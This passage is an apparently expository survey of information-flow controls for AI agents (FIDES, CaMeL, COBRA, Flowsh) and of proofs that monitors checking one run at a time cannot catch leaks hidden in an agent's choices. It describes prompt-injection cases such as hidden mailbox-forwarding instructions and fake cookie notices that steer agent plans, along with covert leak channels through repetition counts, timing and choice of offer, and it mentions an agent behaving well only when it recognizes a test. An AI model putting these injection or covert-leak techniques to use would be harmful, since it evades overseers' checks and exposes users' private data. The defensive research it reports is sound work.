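Suppose Alex asks an assistant to summarize the three latest emails and send the summary to Mona, Alex's manager. One of the emails quotes a customer's message, which contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. FIDES handles the task in three stages:

1. **Labelling.** Alex's request gets the label "trusted". The emails get the label "untrusted", because outsiders can influence what they contain. Each email also gets a list of permitted readers, which FIDES takes from its sender and recipients.
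2. **Spreading.** Anything the assistant computes from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. It is untrusted if any source was, and only people who could read every source may read it. If the emails' readers are {Alex, Mona, Lee}, {Alex, Mona, Ravi} and {Alex, Mona}, the summary's readers are {Alex, Mona}.
3. **Checking.** One rule says that only trusted data may influence the decision to take a consequential action. Another says that data may go only to its permitted readers. Designers choose which rules apply to each tool.

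In a simple agent, the model reads the emails itself. Nobody can tell which words influenced it, so everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. At the last stage, the check would block the attacker's forwarding request, but a rule that requires a trusted decision would also block the summary.

FIDES avoids this by hiding the emails from the model that plans the work. It stores them in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner calls a second, "quarantined" model to write the summary into another variable, then sends that variable to Mona. The planner has read nothing untrusted, so both rules allow the message. The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools and so cannot forward anything. The instruction could still spoil the summary, for example by making the quarantined model return an empty one.

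Simon Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023, and CaMeL uses it too. CaMeL's planner writes the entire plan, as a short program, before the agent reads any outside data (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*). FIDES's planner chooses one step at a time. It may open a variable and read the contents, but from then on its decisions carry the contents' label.

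### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and 36 tasks that an attacker tries to inject. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent without label checks, and none succeeded with the checks on. When the agent hid data in variables but didn't check labels, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planner could still choose to open the variables.

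The checks also blocked legitimate work. These are the percentages of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Setting | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES did worse than the simple agent in the travel setting, where many tools were safe to use even after reading untrusted data and GPT-4o struggled to use variables. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's score there from 41 to 68 percent. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report that CaMeL had a 67 percent completion rate on the same benchmark. They attribute many of the failures to CaMeL treating all untrusted data as equally risky.

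Some FIDES failures arose because the planner did not know the rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, a version that shows the planner the rules and the current labels and makes it justify opening a variable. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for data. If an email lists ten errands, the user can approve the email once instead of each of the ten actions. With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 percent of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 24.3 percent for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action.

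Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. This is difficult because CaMeL's planner is not allowed to see the screen. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection, the protected version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. On a smaller set of tasks, FIDES's step-by-step planning did about as well as CaMeL's planning, but it used 29.6 times as much text as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL's.

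### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES restricts the copying of data but not what an observer can infer from the sequence of tool calls. A small example shows the difference. A clinic's assistant can read a patient's test result and post notices on a public web page. Two notices are ready, one with the opening hours and one with the parking rules. The assistant follows this policy:

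- If the result is positive, post the opening hours.
- If the result is negative, post the parking rules.

The rule about permitted readers checks the label on the text the assistant sends. Both notices are labeled public because neither was computed from the test result, so the rule allows either. But anyone who knows the code can read the result off the web page. Programmers call this an implicit flow because the secret escapes through the steps the program takes rather than through copied data.

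The property that FIDES does guarantee is called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ be all the data in the system at the start, and write d₁ ~ d₂ if d₂ contains the same public data but possibly different secrets. Starting from d₁, the agent takes some series of steps, and the function g describes the combined effect of those steps on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) ~ g(d₂) for every d₂ with d₁ ~ d₂

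In other words, if someone replays exactly the same steps on data with different secrets, the public outcome must stay the same. Noninterference requires the same even if the agent may choose its steps afresh for the different secrets. For the clinic, the two tests give these answers:

| What the assistant does | Same steps, other test result | New run, other test result |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the result to the web page | Page changes | Page changes |
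| Picks a notice according to the result | Page stays the same | Page changes |
| Always posts the opening hours | Page stays the same | Page stays the same |

Explicit secrecy forbids only copying the patient's result to the page. An assistant that uses the result to choose which notice to post still passes, because posting the opening hours has the same effect on the page whatever the result is. Each notice can reveal one bit, which is the whole secret in this example.

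*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives a test for such influence on an agent. The test replaces something the agent has read with neutral content and checks whether the agent still makes the same tool call. If the call changes or disappears, although it contained none of the original content, that content influenced the agent's choice. The paper notes that this influence is harder for systems like FIDES to trace than copied text, because tracing it requires knowing what the agent would have done without that content.

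### Why FIDES does not aim for noninterference

Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as "too restrictive". They argue that to enforce it, FIDES would essentially have to forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had used a tool that might read a secret. An assistant that had read one confidential email could not post a public notice for the rest of the task. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones, also enforce only explicit secrecy.

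The clinic's assistant would satisfy noninterference even if it read every test result, as long as it posted the opening hours whatever the results were. But Pandey and colleagues' impossibility proof also applies to label checks, so a monitor that checks one run at a time can be safe only if it stops this harmless assistant too.

In an ordinary program, an engineer can often show that a particular value has no effect on a particular output. *GIF* (2026) argues that this property, called noninterference, is too strong a target for language-model agents, because any word a model reads may slightly affect any word it writes later. A system that allows no information flow then either blocks far too much or needs an impractical amount of computation, so the paper proposes measuring how much information flows instead.

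CaMeL has similar leaks. Tallam and Miller describe a plan that reads a secret number and requests a web page that many times. Every request is identical and contains nothing secret, but the site's owner can learn the number by counting them. A plan can also reveal one bit by stopping with an error only if the secret meets some condition, or more than one bit by waiting for a length of time that depends on the secret.

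For loops like this, they recommend a STRICT mode. When a secret determines the number of repetitions, this mode either blocks actions that change anything or asks the user to confirm them. They also suggest capping the number of repetitions, although a cap of 15 still allows 16 possible counts, including zero, and so can leak up to 4 bits. Combining the requests into one works better, provided that its size doesn't depend on the secret either. For the other two leaks, they recommend handling errors in the same way as successes and making every operation take as long as its slowest case. They eventually want a machine-checked proof that a rebuilt CaMeL satisfies noninterference, except through channels that its designers have approved.

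### Fixing the plan in advance

A plan without branches or data-dependent loops leaves the agent no choice of tool calls. If the planner wrote the plan from the user's request alone, the sequence of calls cannot depend on anything the agent reads later. When the agent sends a summary to Mona, for example, it makes the same calls whatever the emails contain.

Other tasks require the agent to look at data before it can choose its next step. Costa and colleagues put only 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks in this group, but 43.8 percent of its banking tasks. A fixed plan handles these tasks by including branches. The quarantined model answers a yes-or-no question about the data it sees, and the answer determines which branch the agent follows.

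Outside data cannot add a step to such a plan, but it can influence which of the existing steps the agent takes. A plan with b yes-or-no branches and no loops has at most 2ᵇ paths, so the choice of path can carry up to b bits of information. Foerster and colleagues found an average of 3.7 branches in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo and 39.7 in their own plans for operating a computer. Many of the branches in the computer plans are fallbacks for failed clicks, and the agent reaches only some of them in any one run, so the choice of path carries fewer than 39.7 bits on average.

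An attacker can also exploit the branches in a plan, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". Many websites show a cookie notice, so plans often include a step that looks for one and dismisses it. The team put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent clicked on it, as its plan specified, and ended up on the attacker's website. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code revealed the fake in simple banners but not in interactive ones. A second model that checked the first one's answers could not reliably catch fake notices without also rejecting many harmless ones.

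*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a fixed plan helps against attacks of this kind. In 74 test cases, the attack succeeded 67 times against an ordinary agent and 65 times against one with a fixed plan. The fixed-plan agent was Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL, which leaves out CaMeL's rules about data. The paper's own system, COBRA, sets limits for each branch before the agent looks at any page. These can restrict which sites the agent contacts, which operations it performs and which values it enters. None of 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, and it kept 97 percent of its performance on tasks without an attack.

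These limits narrow what each branch can do but do not make the choice between branches safe. Zingrillo and colleagues say COBRA does not establish whether a branch's condition is true or limit how many times the agent repeats a permitted operation. If the user's permission depends on something that only an untrusted page could confirm, the planner is supposed to ask the user before it starts. For the clinic, COBRA could ensure that one branch posts only the opening hours and the other only the parking rules, but the web page would still show the test result to anyone who knew the code.

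### Answers with only a few possible values

FIDES can give its planner information about hidden data without showing it the data. Suppose Alex asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any requested meeting to the calendar. The planner's next step depends only on whether there is a request, so it doesn't need the text. It sends a yes-or-no question to the quarantined model, and software restricts the model's output to those two answers. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model put the date, time and participants into a variable, then passes that variable to the calendar.

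The answer's label records that it is a yes or no, so a rule can allow the planner to act on it even though it comes from untrusted emails. A single bit cannot contain an attacker's instructions. The planner can also offer a short list of options, such as "schedule a meeting", "send an out-of-office reply" and "forward the email". A choice from three options carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits.

An attacker can still control the answer. Anyone who can email Alex can produce a "yes" by asking for a meeting, and the details that go into the calendar come from the same email. This does little harm when the result is a calendar entry, but the same kind of yes-or-no answer could determine whether the assistant pays an invoice.

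How well the labels protect secrets depends on how many questions the planner asks. Costa and colleagues' labels distinguish a yes-or-no answer from a longer text, but they don't record the number of answers. Under their rule for combining labels, twenty yes-or-no answers together get the same type of label as one. A designer who wanted to limit the total information revealed would need a running budget, like the one for database queries.

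The AgentDojo results don't measure how well restricted answers work in practice. Costa and colleagues left them out of the version they tested because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need them.

### Commands with unpredictable effects

CaMeL and FIDES were built for tools whose effects are known beforehand, such as sending an email. But programming agents do much of their work by typing commands into a shell. One short command can start other programs, which may read hundreds of files and contact several websites.

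*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026) extends label checks to the shell by watching what each command does. Flowsh runs the command in a sandbox, records every file the command opens and every site it contacts, and combines all their labels into one. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished and the label has passed the check. It checks network requests before they leave, because nobody can take them back. Files keep their labels, so a secret that one agent saves is still marked as secret when another agent opens the file later.

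In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to find published work related to a confidential project and compare it with the project. One of the papers the agent downloads contains an instruction to install a program that would send the project's design document to an attacker. The agent can search, download and read without approval, and Flowsh prompts the user only when the agent tries to install and run the program.

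Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox on 17 office tasks, using GPT-6.2 Sol and running each task three times. In one set of tests, a simulated user answered approval requests without mistakes, and in the other, nobody was available to approve anything. For the attacks, they assumed the worst case, that the attacker completely controls the model once it has read the hidden instruction.

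| | Permissive sandbox | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, with approvals | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Tasks completed, without approvals | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Successful attacks, without approvals | 51 of 51 | 0 of 40 |

On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 harder tasks for the shell, Flowsh needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task than the permissive sandbox. This should help real users, who tend to stop reading approval requests. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve about 93 percent of its programming agent's requests. The researchers have not yet tested whether the information Flowsh gives users helps them make better decisions.

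Flowsh also prevents some leaks that occur through the agent's choice of actions. Its label covers the whole command, so after a command has read both secret and untrusted data, Flowsh blocks every request to a site that may not receive the secret, whatever the request contains. An attacker could not have the agent spell out a password by choosing which approved links to open, because Flowsh would block them all. This also causes false alarms, because Flowsh will block a request even if it has nothing to do with the confidential file the command opened earlier.

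This protection has a large exception. By default, Flowsh lets secret data go to any site that the sandbox allows, as long as the agent and the command have read only trusted data. FIDES's designers justify the same exception by arguing that a disclosure made without an attacker's influence is presumably intended. But a model can also disclose data by mistake, or because of a habit from training that its user doesn't know about. Kim and colleagues say that users can guard against this by removing the exception, but that they then get more requests for approval and the agent completes fewer tasks without help.

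### Labels in Microsoft's products

Microsoft has begun to build label checks into its own software. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support in the command-line version of GitHub Copilot and in Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. It also describes how the GitHub service that agents use to read projects can now label data from public projects as public and untrusted, and data from private projects as private and trusted. If a stranger comments on a public project, telling an agent to publish private code, the agent ends up labeled both untrusted and private, and the check stops it from posting publicly.

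The labels can also catch leaks that involve no attacker. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an assistant to answer the emails in an inbox. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not supposed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. After the assistant has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot reply to Marco on its own.

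In Copilot, the checks so far apply only to selected GitHub tools, and users have to turn them on. Microsoft's developer documentation lists FIDES in Agent Framework as experimental and available only in Python.

Microsoft also publishes a sample rule for sending messages in Teams, its workplace chat service. The rule compares the message's permitted readers with the channel's members only if the assistant has read something untrusted. Otherwise it allows the message, whoever is in the channel. Under a rule like that, the clinic's assistant could post the test result openly instead of using a code.

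## A scheduling assistant whose offers reveal private reasons

The clinic's assistant revealed a test result by choosing between two harmless notices. Pandey and colleagues examine the same weakness in an assistant that a user asks to find a time for a team meeting next week. The assistant is allowed to tell the user's colleagues when the user is free or busy, but not why.

Suppose slots 10 and 11 are both free, and the user is busy in another slot. The assistant offers slot 10 if the busy slot holds an ordinary meeting and slot 11 if it holds a confidential interview. Both offers are true, and the user has allowed both. But a colleague who has noticed the pattern, or who planted the instruction behind it, can tell from an offer of slot 11 that the user has an interview.

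In both cases the assistant collects the calendar entries, reduces them to free and busy slots, and reports an offer. All three steps pass a per-action check.

### The purpose rule

The user doesn't mind an offer of slot 11, only an offer that depends on the reason for the busy slot. That dependence shows up when two runs differ in nothing but the reason:

| | Run a | Run b |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find a time for a team meeting | Find a time for a team meeting |
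| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Reason for the busy slot | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Offer | Slot 10 | Slot 11 |

Pandey and colleagues turn this comparison into a rule. For each run t, they define:

- low(t): the public input, such as the request and its stated purpose
- hi(t): the private context that the assistant can read, here the full calendar
- D(hi(t)): the part of that context that the purpose authorizes the assistant to use, here whether each slot is free or busy
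- obs(t): what the assistant discloses
- α(obs(t)): the part of the disclosure that matters, here the slots offered, any reason attached, the level of detail and the recipient

Let S be the set of all runs that the assistant can produce. The purpose rule requires that for every t and t′ in S,

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Under the rule, two runs with the same public input and the same authorized view must disclose the same information. Runs a and b match on both, but their offers differ, so an assistant that can produce both runs breaks the rule.

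The rule is a form of noninterference with an exception for what the user has agreed to share. It closely resembles "observational determinism", which Clarkson and Schneider discuss in their work on relational properties. Observational determinism requires two runs that look the same to a public observer at the start to keep looking the same.

### Why a monitor of single runs can flag nothing

The main theorem concerns monitors that judge each run by itself and never raise a false alarm, which means that they never flag a run that complies with the rule. It states that such a monitor detects no violation of the purpose rule at all. The proof has four steps:

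1. Take any run t, and consider the set that contains only t. The rule compares pairs of runs, and the only pair available is t with itself.
2. A run always discloses the same thing as itself, so this set satisfies the rule.
3. A monitor that flagged t would therefore raise a false alarm. A monitor that never raises one has to let t pass.
4. Since t could be any run, the monitor has to let every run pass, including every run of a leaky assistant.

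A second assistant might offer slot 11 whatever the reason for the busy slot, so its offer leaks nothing about that reason. When the user has an interview, this assistant's run is identical to the leaky assistant's, so a monitor that stops one must also stop the other.

The proof holds however capable the monitor is and however much of the run it can see. Even a monitor that has the full calendar and information about the interview has no grounds to reject slot 11.

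The theorem sets a very strict standard for false alarms. Suppose the assistant writes in its notes, "The user has an interview, so I'll offer slot 11." Any sensible monitor would stop it. Under the theorem, stopping it would still count as a false alarm, because some other assistant, however unlikely, might write that note and offer slot 11 every time.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, replaces this all-or-nothing result with a limit that depends on how different leaky and clean runs look. Xu scores monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of two percentages: the share of leaky runs that the monitor blocks and the share of clean runs that it approves. Guessing earns 50 percent. Let A be the set of runs that the monitor approves, and let P₀(A) and P₁(A) be the probabilities that a clean run and a leaky run fall into that set. Then

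balanced accuracy = ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½TV

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the two probabilities over all sets of runs. It is 0 if clean and leaky runs look exactly alike and 1 if they never do.

A clean assistant might choose between slots 10 and 11 by tossing a coin. If half of the user's busy slots are interviews, the leaky assistant also offers each slot half the time. TV is then 0, so a monitor that sees the offers but not the reasons can only guess which assistant it is watching.

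If only one busy slot in ten is an interview, the leaky assistant offers slot 10 in 90 percent of runs, compared with 50 percent for the clean assistant. TV is 0.4, so the best possible score is 70 percent. To reach it, the monitor has to block every offer of slot 10 and allow every offer of slot 11. It then blocks half of the clean assistant's offers and allows the leaky assistant's offers that reveal an interview.

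### When the rule stops being relational

Checking the purpose rule requires comparing runs only if the assistant has some freedom in what it discloses. More exactly, there must be two possible runs, a and b, with the same public input and authorized view but different disclosures. Pandey and colleagues prove that the rule is relational when such a pair exists and trivial when it doesn't.

If the pair exists, no list of acceptable runs can replace the rule. Each run satisfies the rule by itself, so both would have to be on the list. But then an assistant that produces both would pass the check, even though the rule forbids producing both.

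If no such pair exists, every assistant satisfies the rule. This would happen, for instance, if α did not depend on the offer, so that no difference between offers counted as a disclosure.

A more useful way to reach the same result is to narrow the permitted set. For the agent's permissions as a whole, it matters only whether such a pair exists among the runs that the other checks allow. Suppose a check requires the assistant to offer the earliest free slot and never to stay silent. The assistant then has no choice that could reveal the secret, as with the fixed replies on the help forum.

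This makes the assistant somewhat less convenient, because an assistant that must offer the earliest slot cannot spare its user a meeting at eight in the morning. The user could add a written preference, such as "no meetings before ten", to the authorized view. But each preference must be specific enough that offers can be checked against it. An instruction like "use your judgment" would give the assistant back the freedom that makes the leak possible.

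### Assistants that choose at random

As stated, the purpose rule is too strict for assistants that choose partly at random. If an assistant tosses a coin to choose between slots 10 and 11, two runs with the same authorized view can produce different offers. This breaks the rule, even though the offer reveals nothing about the interview.

For such assistants, Pandey and colleagues therefore adapt the probabilistic version of noninterference. Write Y for the relevant part of the disclosure, α(obs), and H for the private context that the purpose does not authorize, here the reason. For every possible offer y,

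P(Y = y | low, D(hi), H = h) must be the same for every reason h

The coin-tossing assistant satisfies this, because it offers slot 11 half the time whether or not the user has an interview.

The impossibility result also applies to monitors that have access to the public input, the authorized view and the offer from one run, but not the reason. Both the coin-tossing assistant and the leaky one can produce any combination of these that can occur, such as an offer of slot 11 when slots 10 and 11 are free. The monitor receives the same information in both cases, so an alarm would be wrong for the coin-tosser and no alarm would miss the leak. Pandey and colleagues show that this construction works for every possible observation, so no such monitor can be right about all assistants.

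Comparing many runs helps but can never give certainty, because after any finite number of runs, a slightly leaky assistant's results could look almost the same as a clean one's. Xu calculated that if the secret changes the probability of some response by ε, the number of runs a reliable test needs per condition grows as 1/ε². If an interview raises the chance of slot 11 from 50 to 60 percent, the test needs on the order of 100 runs with an interview and 100 without. If the chance rises only to 51 percent, it needs on the order of 10,000 of each. For an assistant that always makes the same choice in the same situation, one run of each is enough.

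### Nine language models as judges

Pandey and colleagues wrote a program called AL-Synth to find leaks like this one automatically. It uses a logic solver and no language model. The solver takes two copies of a small model of the assistant and looks for the shortest pair of runs in which every action passes its check, the public input and the authorized view match, and the disclosures differ. The interview case is one such pair.

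The team then asked nine language models to check for this kind of leak one action at a time. They prepared ten scenarios, which varied the two slots, the hidden reason, the wording of the task and the order of the two runs. Each model judged each scenario three times, for 30 trials per model. The team also added two controls. In the harmless control, the assistant offered the same slot whatever the reason. In the other, an injected instruction made the assistant forward material to an outsider, which a check on single actions should catch.

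Finally, the same models saw both runs of the leaky pair together. The table gives the number of trials, out of 30, in which each model objected:

| Model | Leak, one action at a time | Harmless control | Forwarding to an outsider | Leak, both runs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Qwen3.7-max, Qwen3-30B (each) | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
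| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 | 0 | 30 | 17 |

All nine models caught the forwarding every time, so they were not simply approving everything. Kimi objected to the leak in 3 of the 180 actions it judged, but both Kimi and DeepSeek objected about as often to harmless actions, so these objections don't show that Kimi had noticed anything. The judges' approvals were reasonable, because none of the actions they approved was wrong on its own.

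The 30 trials are less independent than they look because Pandey and colleagues ran every model at a setting that makes its answers nearly repeatable. The three repetitions therefore mainly measure whether a model repeats its answer. A model that flagged every pair would also have scored 30 out of 30, and they don't report how often the models objected to harmless pairs when shown both runs together.

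Xu's experiments help here, because balanced accuracy counts objections to clean runs as errors. Xu built 40 cases in which a customer asks an assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant may give another customer's by mistake. Clean and leaky answers looked exactly alike. Nine models acted as monitors, with these average scores:

| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy |
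|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% |
| One run, with instructions to imagine a second and compare | 50.4% |
| Two real runs, without instructions on what to compare | 65.8% |
| Two real runs, with instructions on what to compare | 90.0% |

Imagining a second run didn't help because the models could not predict it. Their imagined answer matched the real one 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for picking at random from the four possible answers. Usually, the models repeated the answer they had already seen.

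These results also make Llama's 17 out of 30 less surprising. A monitor needs both runs, but it also has to compare the right things. In a case as simple as the calendar, ordinary software could make this comparison more reliably than a language model. Once someone has defined D and α, the software only has to check whether the offers differ when the free slots match.

Pandey and colleagues repeated the demonstration in LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for building agents. Their workflow read the calendar, combined the entries and proposed a slot. The guard checked the agent's permission to use each tool, the data's purpose label and source, and the user's consent to the action. It approved all three steps whether the calendar contained an ordinary meeting or an interview, although the agent proposed slot 10 in one case and slot 11 in the other. AL-Synth flagged the difference by comparing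 the two runs.

The replication shows that the gap also occurs outside the team's abstract model. Pandey and colleagues say this doesn't reveal a flaw in LangGraph, because any guard that checks one action at a time would have the same gap. The replication also doesn't show how often assistants leak information this way, since the team set up the leak to see whether the guard would catch it.

### Six safeguards compared by design

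Pandey and colleagues also asked how much existing safeguards could catch. They distinguish eight kinds of failure, including the leak through a choice of slots, straying from the user's task, passing on data from an untrusted source, disclosing more than the user consented to, and using delegated authority without checking that it is still valid.

Of the six safeguards, CaMeL and FIDES label data and follow the labels. RTBAS and SAFEFLOW also track where data comes from and where it goes. Task Shield checks whether each action serves the user's task. The simplest safeguard has a person approve every use of a tool.

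| Safeguard | What it examines | Kinds of failure covered, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | The current action | 0 |
| Task Shield | The action and the user's task | 1 |
| RTBAS | Labels and dependencies between data | 3 |
| CaMeL | The flow of data through the plan, and permissions | 5 |
| FIDES | Labels for secrecy and trust | 7 |
| SAFEFLOW | Labels and the origin of data | 7 |

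None of the six compares two runs with the same purpose, and all of them miss the leak through the choice of slots. FIDES and SAFEFLOW miss only this kind of leak, though they raise some false alarms in covering one of the other seven.

Pandey and colleagues derived these numbers from the safeguards' published designs, without running any of the software. They defined nine levels of monitor, each able to observe more than the one below, and assigned every safeguard to the highest level its design could support. They then used AL-Synth to determine which kinds of failure a monitor at each level can catch. An exhaustive search of small models gave the same answer for all 72 combinations of level and failure.

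*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, discusses a flaw that other researchers found in CaMeL's code. A variable can keep its "trusted" label even though its value depends on an untrusted condition, particularly if the program skipped a branch that would have changed the value. The code may therefore miss some failures that CaMeL's design would catch.

Some of the placements are debatable. The zero for approval by a person seems harsh, because users generally know what they asked for and might well notice an unrelated action. But neither the debatable placements nor a bug would change the finding about the choice of slots. A bug cannot let a safeguard compare runs, and a person who sees only "Offer slot 11?" has no more reason to refuse than a program does.

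The survey is also small. *MELON* (2025), a defense against prompt injection that is not among the six, does compare runs. It reruns the agent on the same material with a neutral prompt in place of the user's task. If the agent makes a similar tool call in both runs, the call probably came from instructions hidden in the material, so MELON treats it as an attack. MELON wouldn't catch the leak about the interview, because it changes the user's task, not the calendar. But it shows that developers can build a safeguard for AI agents around a second run.

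### Deciding what the purpose authorizes

The purpose rule depends on people deciding what the assistant may use (D) and which differences in its disclosures matter (α). Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions can take substantial judgment in realistic work. The theorem holds for any choice of D and α, but a mistaken choice changes what an auditor will report as a leak.

Suppose the interview is on the other side of town. A good assistant would offer slot 11 instead of slot 10 to leave time for the journey. This reveals something about the busy slot, but many users would want it anyway. If D includes only free and busy slots, an auditor will report the offer as a violation. If D also includes travel time, the assistant may let its user's colleagues infer that the user will be away from the office. The user has to decide whether travel time matters more than privacy, and probably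 hasn't thought about it when asking for a meeting.

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict in a test where several assistants, each with a private calendar, had to agree on meeting times. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little about its user's calendar. It also mentioned its own costs or constraints much less often than the other models, in 6.3 percent of cases compared with 29.2 percent. When some appointments were much harder to move than others, its games divided the inconvenience least evenly. The other assistants couldn't account for a burden they didn't know about. The result might have been fairer if the users had authorized their assistants to say how hard each appointment was to move, but that would also have revealed which appointments were more likely to be important.

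The choice of α is just as difficult. In one of Xu's experiments, the assistant's reply could leak through either the detail the customer requested or a passing remark. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7 percent of leaks in that detail but only 1.4 percent of leaks in the remark. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4 percent of leaks in the remark, but they also flagged 75.7 percent of clean replies because the wording varied between runs. For the scheduling assistant, comparing only the slots would miss a leak through the tone of the message, while comparing the full text would raise an alarm over the difference between "Does Tuesday suit you?" and "How about Tuesday?".

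*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) defines purpose differently. It starts from rules such as the American requirement that hospital staff use medical information only for certain purposes, including treatment. It defines purpose through planning, so whether an action is for a purpose depends on its place in a plan to achieve that purpose. The model excludes redundant actions, which contribute nothing to the plan. Under this approach, an auditor might object to the scheduling assistant reading the reason, since it only needed to know that the slot was busy. The auditor would have less reason to object to the offer, because slots 10 and 11 serve the purpose equally well. Pandey and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary and say that nobody has yet reconciled them.

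*Purpose IR* (2026) tries to make the authorized view explicit by translating the user's purpose into a program that specifies which facts may contribute to each output. If two sets of private data match on all of those facts, their other differences cannot affect the factual information that the agent keeps and reuses. This guarantee depends on a correct translation of what the user wanted, and it does not cover side effects on the agent's surroundings.

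### Monitors that accept false alarms

Under the theorem, a monitor can still enforce a stricter rule, of the kind Schneider described, that sometimes stops an innocent assistant. It could, for example, block every offer once the assistant has read why a slot is busy. But if the calendar software shows the reasons along with the times, the assistant could never arrange a meeting.

The monitor could ask the user to confirm a flagged offer instead of blocking it, so a false alarm need not stop the offer. But a user who sees one offer at a time has the same difficulty judging it as the monitor does.

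Pandey and colleagues say that a designer who wants to detect these leaks has three options: accept false alarms, audit the assistant offline in varied situations, or compare runs while it is in use. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) notes that a monitor that compares runs may have to store every run it has seen and check each new one against all of them, so memory and computing time keep growing. After 10,000 runs, there are nearly 50 million pairs. Most of these would be useless for the scheduling assistant, because two users, or one user in two different weeks, rarely have exactly the same free slots.

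Instead of waiting for a match, the monitor could create the second run itself. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) explores this approach. The monitor would copy the calendar, replace the interview with an ordinary meeting and ask the assistant again. Xu obtained the second runs in the customer data experiments this way. Creating the second run at least doubles the work, and Xu warns that an agent that recognizes the test could behave well only during the test.

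### From two slots to real calendars

Pandey and colleagues' evidence about the monitors is much stronger than their evidence about the assistants. The theorem covers every monitor that examines single runs, and more realistic tasks would not weaken it. But the experiments use a few slots, a three-step task and a leak the team constructed. In a separate audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the team found no leak of this kind in 80 trials.

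Small synthetic tests can also contain clues that give away the answer. In an early version of Xu's test, the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could do better than chance without understanding the question. Two leading language models had reviewed and approved all 40 cases. Correcting the mistake overturned three of Xu's findings. Pandey and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by varying the slots and the order of the runs, but they used only ten scenarios.

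So far, researchers have found much more evidence of assistants revealing private information openly than through the offers they make. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents on 117 tasks involving personal calendars, messages, shopping lists and other apps. In one example, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent includes personal items from the same shopping list. On average, the agents disclosed something they shouldn't have in 67.9 percent of the tasks, with rates ranging from 13.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Goel and Gurevych chose tasks that tempt agents to share too much, so rates in everyday use are probably lower.

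A monitor that checks one run at a time can catch these disclosures, because the private item appears in the message. Goel and Gurevych found most of them by comparing the text with a list of items the agent should have left out. Simple countermeasures reduced the leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points in runs where the agents attempted the task, and the agents also completed more of their tasks. These disclosures are probably the more urgent problem for most companies.

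As assistants stop making such obvious mistakes, a larger share of the remaining leaks may come through their choices. Zou and colleagues' test suggests what these leaks might look like. Five assistants, each with a private calendar of 16 slots, exchanged messages to arrange five meetings. None of the seven models tested revealed the private reason for an appointment, but the assistants still learned about one another's calendars from the negotiations. Zou and colleagues measured this by asking each assistant to estimate how likely each slot in another's calendar was to be occupied. DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked the most, and Llama 4 Maverick the least.

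Much of that information was necessary, since nobody can arrange a meeting without revealing something about when they are free. The test did not measure whether the assistants' offers also revealed why a person was busy. To find out, a researcher could keep the free and busy slots the same, replace an ordinary appointment with a sensitive one, and see whether the assistant proposes different times. Pandey and colleagues say the natural next step is to take measurements on realistic tasks with many tools.

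## A coding agent whose permitted steps add up to a leak

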